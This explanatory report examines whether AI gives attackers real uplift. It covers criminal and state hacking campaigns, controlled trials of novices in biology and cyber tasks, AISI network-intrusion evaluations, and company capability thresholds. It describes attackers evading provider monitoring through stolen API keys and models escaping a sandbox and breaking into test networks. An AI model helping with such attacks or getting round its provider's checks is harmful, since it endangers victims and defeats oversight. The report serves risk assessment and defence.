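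| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Stole data on about 200 customers of one software company; in another case went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | Nearly all the work in the theft from the software company |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and took student and citizen records | Searched security products for unknown flaws, with more than a dozen possible finds in a month |
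| The Russian-speaking espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 identity records from one of them | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data |

Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This expert judgement could well be right, but nobody timed a human team doing the same work. The company also chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. None of the hackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the results come from AI that was already weaker than the best available.

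The attacks were mostly familiar. The hackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money. This fits Google's findings from February and May that attackers can use AI on an industrial scale to do things they already knew how to do.

### Has the harm gone up?

By late 2026, attackers of every kind are clearly using AI. It is much less certain whether AI has increased the total harm to victims, because the reports from Anthropic and Google describe individual cases and don't measure attacks or losses across the economy.

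Individual cases also don't show how AI-assisted attacks compare in scale with earlier ones. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had each paid a $500,000 ransom, the criminal would have made $8.5 million, though Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. In 2017, long before useful AI hacking tools existed, the Russian military's NotPetya malware spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and caused at least $10 billion in damage, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. That is more than a thousand times the hypothetical ransom total. The true gap is smaller because ransom payments leave out the cost of repairs and lost business, but the worst cyberattacks didn't need AI.

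Greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater damage either. Anthropic calls autonomy and damage "separate axes" and notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. The damage depends mainly on what the victim had that was worth stealing or breaking.

AI is more likely to raise total harm by making small victims worth attacking. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into a small company takes $2,000 of a hacker's time and has a 5% chance of earning $20,000. The average return is $1,000, which is less than the cost, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $400, the same attack makes an average profit of $600. Thousands of small companies, schools and clinics could then become worthwhile targets, which would increase the number of victims but lower the average loss.

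Crime statistics could reveal such a pattern, but it would be hard to show from them that AI caused it. Victims can report what an intruder took but usually don't know whether the intruder used a chatbot. Total losses also change with police operations, reporting rules and victims' willingness to pay. For a more convincing comparison, researchers could follow similar organisations over several years and check whether attacks rose fastest on those once too small to be worth the effort.

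Another sign would be attackers turning published flaws into working exploits faster. When a company releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit and a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets attackers finish in 2 days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, and it would have to install the fix by day 12 to be as safe as before. The change would most hurt organisations that are slow to install fixes, and a national average could hide it.

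### What defenders get from the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, watch for intruders and work through large amounts of evidence. Anthropic used Claude extensively to investigate GTG-1002, and it argues that developers should keep releasing capable models partly because defenders need them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells those models. But refusing to help can also harm defenders. Closed models wouldn't help Hugging Face investigate the break-in to its systems.

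Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about this contest because earlier tools for finding flaws ended up favouring defenders. The security engineer Eric Rescorla is less optimistic in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). He agrees that AI is useful to both sides, and that governments should focus on the effects of misuse because skilled users can always turn to open models. But he thinks the present situation favours attackers and may do so for some time.

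Both views could be right over different periods. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before they release it, and a fix removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. But somebody has to install the fix, and AI does little to speed that up at a clinic with one part-time technician and a ten-year-old server. Attackers only have to find the organisations that haven't installed it. AI may therefore make a large software company more secure while leaving many of its customers more exposed to attack.

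Attackers who use commercial models also risk revealing their plans to the provider, as a bomber does when he types his plan into a chatbot. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used both to disrupt the campaign.

More careful hackers have found ways around this. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let paying customers' software use a model, so his requests appeared to come from the keys' owners and someone else paid for them. Companies that sell or build on AI have also become targets. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

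### Do novices or experts gain more?

The ransomware seller is good evidence that AI helps novices. According to Anthropic, he went from being unable to make ransomware to selling it. AI also helps experts work faster. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking developer who already understood the inner workings of Windows and used Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on a public malware-scanning site within two hours of the code's creation.

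Whether AI's help to novices or to experts matters more depends on whether we measure the percentage increase in successful attacks or the number added. Suppose 1,000 novices each try one attack a year, and AI raises their success rate from 1% to 5%. They succeed five times as often, which adds 40 successful attacks. If AI also helps ten expert groups each go from 20 successful attacks a year to 30, their total rises by only half, but that adds 100 attacks, probably against richer targets. These numbers are invented, and real ones could give the opposite result.

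The known cases suggest that the people who do the most damage with AI usually had some skill already. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group. One of the students in the Chinese-speaking group had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Novices still make mistakes that AI doesn't catch. They may also be easier for a developer to notice, so the records could overstate how many there are or how incompetent they are.

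Anthropic goes further and claims that criminals and states now have the same capabilities and differ mainly in intent. Its evidence doesn't quite support this. The hacktivist and the Russian-speaking group used similar methods, but the group also had phone malware, hijacked hotel networks and knew which Ukrainian officials were worth following. AI seems to have narrowed the gap in technical labour more than the gaps in money, patience and intelligence about targets.

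All these judgements about skill are based on what people typed. An expert who is bored or in a hurry may ask a model to write something simple, and a novice may copy an expert's instructions from a forum. Only a controlled trial could separate the model's contribution from the person's.

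## What do controlled experiments on uplift find?

In a controlled trial of uplift, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups. One group gets AI models and the internet, while the other gets only the internet. Both have the same task and the same amount of time. Random assignment should give the groups a similar mix of ability and patience, so if the people with AI do clearly better, the AI is probably the reason. GAO's tests of chatbots had no such comparison group.

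It is hard to keep the control group from using AI. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and volunteers can ask a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, lists both problems, either of which would make the AI look less useful than it is. Calling an experiment an "uplift study" also doesn't guarantee a good comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because it doesn't specify a study's design or exactly what the researchers measured.

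The best trials concern biology. No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps people make conventional explosives or write malware. The closest substitutes are an exercise in planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies of volunteers attempting hacking challenges.

### Two early studies that found little

The first well-known results came out in January 2024, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) for the research organisation RAND. Small teams played attackers planning a biological attack, with up to seven weeks and no more than 80 hours of work per member. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet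 plus a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) involved more people, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, who worked through tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive.

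A non-significant result means that chance could easily explain the gap between groups, and in a small study chance can explain quite a large gap. With only 15 teams, one unusually good team can change the average. The non-significant results in these small studies therefore aren't evidence that chatbots have no effect.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose AI doubled the share of novices who could finish a task, from 20% to 40%. A trial with 25 people in each group would miss that effect about two times in three. Detecting it four times in five would require about 80 people in each group.

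Both studies also tested models from 2023 and asked for written work, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more realistic trial, run between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, four hours a day, five days a week. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

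The volunteers had five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The volunteers got a goal for each task but no teaching, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

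Hong and colleagues also did more than most researchers to keep the comparison fair. They blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the control group's devices and network. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI for study, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

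Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This gives no sign that AI helped with the whole sequence, but it is also only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer succeeded in either group, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing.

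The results on individual tasks were slightly more favorable to AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Among people who attended nearly every session, this gap was a little larger and was statistically significant, but comparing several tasks in more than one way is likely to turn up a significant difference by chance. The AI group also mastered cell growing about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

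The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and had samples judged blind, so a funder would have had trouble biasing the result.

### What the 1.4-fold estimate allows

Few people finished, so after the trial Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86% chance that it is above 1, meaning that AI raises the success rate.

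The table applies the estimate to two invented tasks. Without AI, 50 of every 1,000 novices can do the first and 200 can do the second.

| Successes per 1,000 without AI | If the multiplier is 0.74 | If it is 1.42 | If it is 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 71 | 131 |
| 200 | 148 | 284 | 524 |

The interval allows for AI reducing the number of people who succeed, perhaps because they waste time on bad advice. It also allows for AI more than doubling that number, which would be alarming if the task were part of making a weapon. But it makes a tenfold gain very unlikely for models from mid-2025, so the fear that a chatbot had already turned ordinary people into competent virologists by then looks wrong.

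A real project involves many tasks, and the gains on each don't necessarily multiply. The same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Three independent gains of 1.42 would nearly triple the number of people who complete all three tasks. The combined gain can be smaller if the people who pass one task are mostly the ones who would pass the next anyway.

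*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if the AI had made no difference, the group using it would have had a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time by chance.

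Those who failed got a second attempt, after which the score was four to three. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the internet-only group didn't rely on the internet alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results. They argue that uplift studies should record in detail how people use the AI and where they fail, rather than aim for statistical significance. Such records are useful, but policymakers also want to know how large the effect is, and a study of ten people is too small to measure that.

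Still, the way the gap narrowed resembles what happened with cell growing in the larger trial. AI seems to have helped people reach the right result sooner, and some of those without it got there with more time. If this pattern is real, an attacker prepared to spend months on a plot gains less from AI than one in a hurry.

### Similar models on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models from about the same period and found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and did computing tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. None of the tasks involved laboratory work.

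AI raised the novices' accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Even the low end of that interval is a substantial gain. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it.

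The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time.

This study's design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 47 people with technical backgrounds to one condition. The other ten participants, who did most of the question sets, switched between working with and without AI from one task to the next. Switching removes differences in ability between the groups, but much of the result depends on those ten people. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online. An effect this large probably wouldn't disappear in a better study, though its size might change.

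People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, on which they scored 0.534 and people without AI scored 0.582, too small a gap to mean much. Everyone had received the scientific paper containing the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the AI's advantage because participants no longer had to find the method. They are cautious about the task because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit to novices comes from helping them find the right source, and those who already have it gain much less. On the virology troubleshooting test, however, AI helped people a great deal in working out what had gone wrong, which a single document often can't do.

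### Why screen and bench results differ

Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better AI probably doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that someone can correctly answer a question about why cells died without being able to keep the next batch alive in a laboratory. That takes clean technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people learn mainly by watching and practising.

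Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, volunteers who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Novices also have trouble knowing which answers to trust. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the others but was correct about as often. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure of an answer. On several of the tests, the AI models did better alone than novices did with AI help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% unaided, while novices with access to AI scored 25.3%. Some of these novices must have had the right answer available and failed to use it.

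Researchers at Los Alamos first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. It kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced technician would have ignored the instruction, but it greatly confused the volunteers.

Asking AI good questions also takes some expertise. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person hacking competition in which experts wrote detailed technical prompts, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors and failed tasks. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

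Some of these obstacles may last longer than others. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so a novice has less need to spot them, and it may also understand a badly worded question. Better text answers help much less with unsteady hands. That obstacle would shrink if AI could watch a person work and correct them, or if automated equipment did the work. Hong and colleagues warn that their result doesn't cover such tools.

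### What carries over to bombs

The study most directly about weapons comes from Amazon, which tested one of its own models before release. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts, most with a little relevant coursework, write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some worked without AI, some had it from the start, and others wrote a plan without AI on the first day and used AI to improve it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

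Amazon counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people improving an existing plan. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. For chemical weapons, AI helped people improve the practical side of an existing plan but not the science. A strict standard prevents false alarms, but a model that falls short of it may still help. Amazon added safeguards for radiological weapons and reports that the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

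Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. The gap between the laboratory and computer-based results suggests that such scores could overstate how much AI helps someone who has to build the weapon. The plans also concerned weapons that very few attackers have used, so the scores are an imperfect guide to how much AI helps with ordinary explosives.

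Several experts told DW that instructions for conventional bombs are fairly easy to find online, so the baseline without AI is probably higher. A would-be bomber is much like the volunteers who received the key virology paper, and help with finding information adds little. The virology scores are more worrying when it comes to help with troubleshooting.

The laboratory trial also makes it plausible that hands-on skill limits bomb-makers, but it can't show by how much. Its volunteers had free materials, proper equipment, laboratory tests of their samples and unlimited attempts. A bomber lacks most of these and can't safely learn from failure, so good advice could help him more than it would help a volunteer, and bad advice would harm him more.

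It is hard to guess which manual tasks will stop a beginner. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Researchers could safely learn more about how much AI helps bomb-makers by having novices assemble and repair unfamiliar but harmless machinery, with and without AI. Until someone does this, any estimate of that help is a guess based on other fields.

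### Hacking trials, and how quickly they date

Hacking is easier to study, because volunteers can break into practice computers without hurting anyone. An early Meta study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), gave 62 employees an hour on one hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 model. Half were expert hackers. The novices completed 22% more stages with AI and the experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

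Everyone in that study did the challenge without AI first, and there was no separate control group. The novices may therefore have improved because they had just practiced for an hour. Meta also had an interest in finding that a model it was about to give away added little risk.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the best trial related to malware, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked 157 people to complete three simulated attacks from beginning to end, and gave a random half of them AI models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate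 by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds.

Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding": AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. In the laboratory trial, too, more people with AI than without it started each task. This kind of help could matter more outside a trial than in one. Volunteers have agreed to take part, and those in the laboratory were paid by the hour, whereas a would-be hacker who doesn't know where to begin may lose interest. AI that gets such people started raises the share who try, a term in the formula for expected harm that a trial of volunteers can't measure.

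These results went out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to the programming agent Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. Their prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human volunteers had been given eight hours and the help of a chatbot, and almost all had failed the harder challenges.

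This experiment tested agents rather than people, so it doesn't measure how many beginners would manage to install the software and choose a target. The practice systems also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. But the experiment makes the earlier result much less reassuring. An agent runs and tests the code itself, so this sort of attack no longer requires the skills the volunteers lacked.

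Laboratory trials also become outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the 2025 laboratory trial was under way, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone could run such a trial for each new model. They suggest running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then designing tests of those points that researchers can repeat cheaply. Sperisen and colleagues want future hacking tests to include people defending the systems.

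## Does help with small attacks predict help with catastrophic ones?

By 2026, an AI agent could carry out a practice hacking attack for someone with no hacking skill, but the best laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, had found that AI gave beginners in biology little benefit. Small misuse today could therefore easily predict catastrophic misuse in one field and not in another, depending on what keeps attacks small now and whether better AI can remove that obstacle.

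### What keeps attacks small

| Field | What usually stops an attacker | What limits the harm if he succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Getting materials, building by hand, the police | A device goes off once, in one place |
| Software | Lack of skill and time | How many systems share the same weakness, and how fast defenders react |
| Biology | Hands-on laboratory skill | Very little, if the disease spreads from person to person |

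Good advice can make a bomb more likely to work and help the bomber choose a more crowded place. But he generally needs much more material or many more bombs to do ten times the damage, and a chatbot can't supply either. AI help with small bombings today is therefore weak evidence that AI will help with catastrophic ones, and is mostly a reason to expect more bombings of about the same size.

Software attacks face few physical limits. Code that breaks into one company may work on every company that runs the same program, and copying it takes almost no effort. A small attack can become a very large one by reaching more targets, as NotPetya did. If AI supplies the skill and the time, it removes the main limits on how large an attack most attackers can carry out.

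Biology offers almost no small attacks to learn from. Someone who fails to grow a virus harms nobody, while someone who succeeds and releases it might start an epidemic. A chatbot's help with a car bomb is poor evidence of how much it would help with a biological attack, because bomb-makers and virologists get stuck on different things. Forecasts about biological attacks have to start from tests of what models and novices can do in biology.

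### Measured progress in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then set challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", and later built whole simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

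AISI also estimates how long a hacking task models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth would bring the length to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about an hour and a half at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since done substantially better than either trend predicted.

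These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer show how long a task must be before the model fails. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable but makes the models look weaker than they are. The trend seems fairly solid. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

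Attacking a whole network is a better test of a model's ability to carry out a large attack than a single task is. AISI's simulated company network "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. In May, a newer version finished in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five by chance. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, built around industrial equipment, which the earlier version had never completed.

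### Why long attacks can arrive suddenly

An attack with many steps can go from nearly impossible to routine while a model's skill at each step improves only slightly. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step, and one failure ends the attack:

| Chance of success at each step | Completes a 4-step attack | Completes a 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 19% |
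| 98% | 92% | 52% |
| 99% | 96% | 72% |

The table shows how small attacks could give a misleading forecast. Between the first row and the last, success at long attacks rises more than twentyfold, but someone watching only short attacks would see a steady, modest rise of less than half. The table doesn't describe any actual model, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others.

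AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, may be an example. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI says it sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

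The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms. An important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI still calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results. The models could probably do better on this network, but a well-run company with a good security team would probably be harder to attack.

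Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Catastrophic harm would probably take more than one such break-in. An attacker trying to shut down a country's hospitals would have to get into many different networks, or find a weakness they share, and keep going after the first victims raised the alarm.

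For software, the first test suggests that AI's ability to help with small attacks does predict its ability to help with larger ones. The models that did best on short tasks also got furthest through the simulated networks. We don't yet know whether greater skill leads to greater harm, because reports of criminal hacking show criminals using AI to carry out familiar attacks on more victims but don't measure the total damage.

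### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous hacking ability. A model is "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

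OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, which the company considers necessary but not sufficient for the High level, and there was no definitive evidence that it had reached that level. *Model Evaluation*, an outside test by the AI security company Irregular, gave some reason to doubt that it had, because the model was strong on single tasks but completed none of the long scenarios.

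By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, this time on more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and used them to escape the browser's protective sandbox, run commands on the computer, and give an ordinary user account full control.

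The two announcements came seven months apart. The abilities may have arrived closer together, since GPT-5.3-Codex might not have reached High. OpenAI writes these definitions and judges its own models against them, so the labels alone are weak evidence. AISI's December result gives the second label some independent support, because the models in that test were given only a goal.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That restriction may not protect people for long. AISI finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, an open-weight model with roughly Astra's hacking abilities will be available for anyone to download sometime between January and April 2027.

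### Two thresholds in biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* summarises the first, CB-1, as the point at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the very rare experts needed to design a new weapon.

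Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the protections meant for a CB-1 model and concluded that the stronger Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds both cover weapons that could do catastrophic damage. They differ mainly in who gets the help, rather than in the size of the attack. A model that really has CB-1 abilities can already help with catastrophic attacks, so there is no need to extrapolate from small ones.

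Anthropic's wording leaves room for doubt about that "if". A cautious company will treat a model as having an ability, and choose safeguards accordingly, before the evidence is complete. The public evidence is mixed. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But the mid-2025 laboratory trial found no significant gain in carrying out such a plan.

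The conclusion that no model has reached CB-2 is also less secure than it may appear. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. These evaluations are slow, which is a problem when the models change every few months. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

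### A forecast from 2023

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive gave the US Senate a forecast specific enough to check. Anthropic had just spent six months studying biological misuse with outside experts. They found that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", there was a substantial risk that AI "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years.

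The extrapolation rested on three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over the two to three years of the forecast. Amodei didn't say how much of that growth models would need before they could supply the missing steps. His argument therefore supported the claim that models would get much better, but the date was closer to an informed guess.

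The forecast came due between July 2025 and July 2026. There was no publicly known large-scale biological attack with AI help in that time, but he hadn't predicted one. He had predicted an ability, and the results on that are mixed:

- Models gained the knowledge early. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Later that spring, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with such weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, as a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains.
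- Judging by the mid-2025 laboratory trial, the practical help hadn't arrived by the start of the period. No comparable trial of models from mid-2026 seems to have come out.

The condition about guardrails makes the forecast hard to refute. Anthropic and other companies did add safeguards, so the lack of an attack could mean either that the safeguards prevented a real danger or that the danger never existed. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a version without the condition, which makes Amodei sound more certain than he was in writing. The laboratory trial is a fairer check than the lack of attacks because its models had their safety filters off, so safeguards couldn't have caused the result.

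Amodei also warned about misuse in hacking, chemistry and nuclear technology, but he was most worried about biology. By the end of 2026, the evidence that AI had dangerous abilities was clearest in hacking. That fits the fact that growing a virus still takes hands-on skill that hacking doesn't require.

### What experts think the risk is

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The 22 skilled general forecasters in the study gave similar answers.

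Most of the experts surveyed thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the higher figure already applied.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, questioned 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median estimate of the risk was still 0.3%. This suggests that o3's result didn't raise forecasters' estimates, though the two surveys aren't directly comparable because they questioned different people and the later one also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. When 65 of the participants learned the result of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

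AI did well on a written test years before most experts expected, but experts then overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' forecasts were less accurate than the general forecasters'. Anyone who predicts catastrophic misuse from test scores could easily overestimate AI's practical help in the same way.

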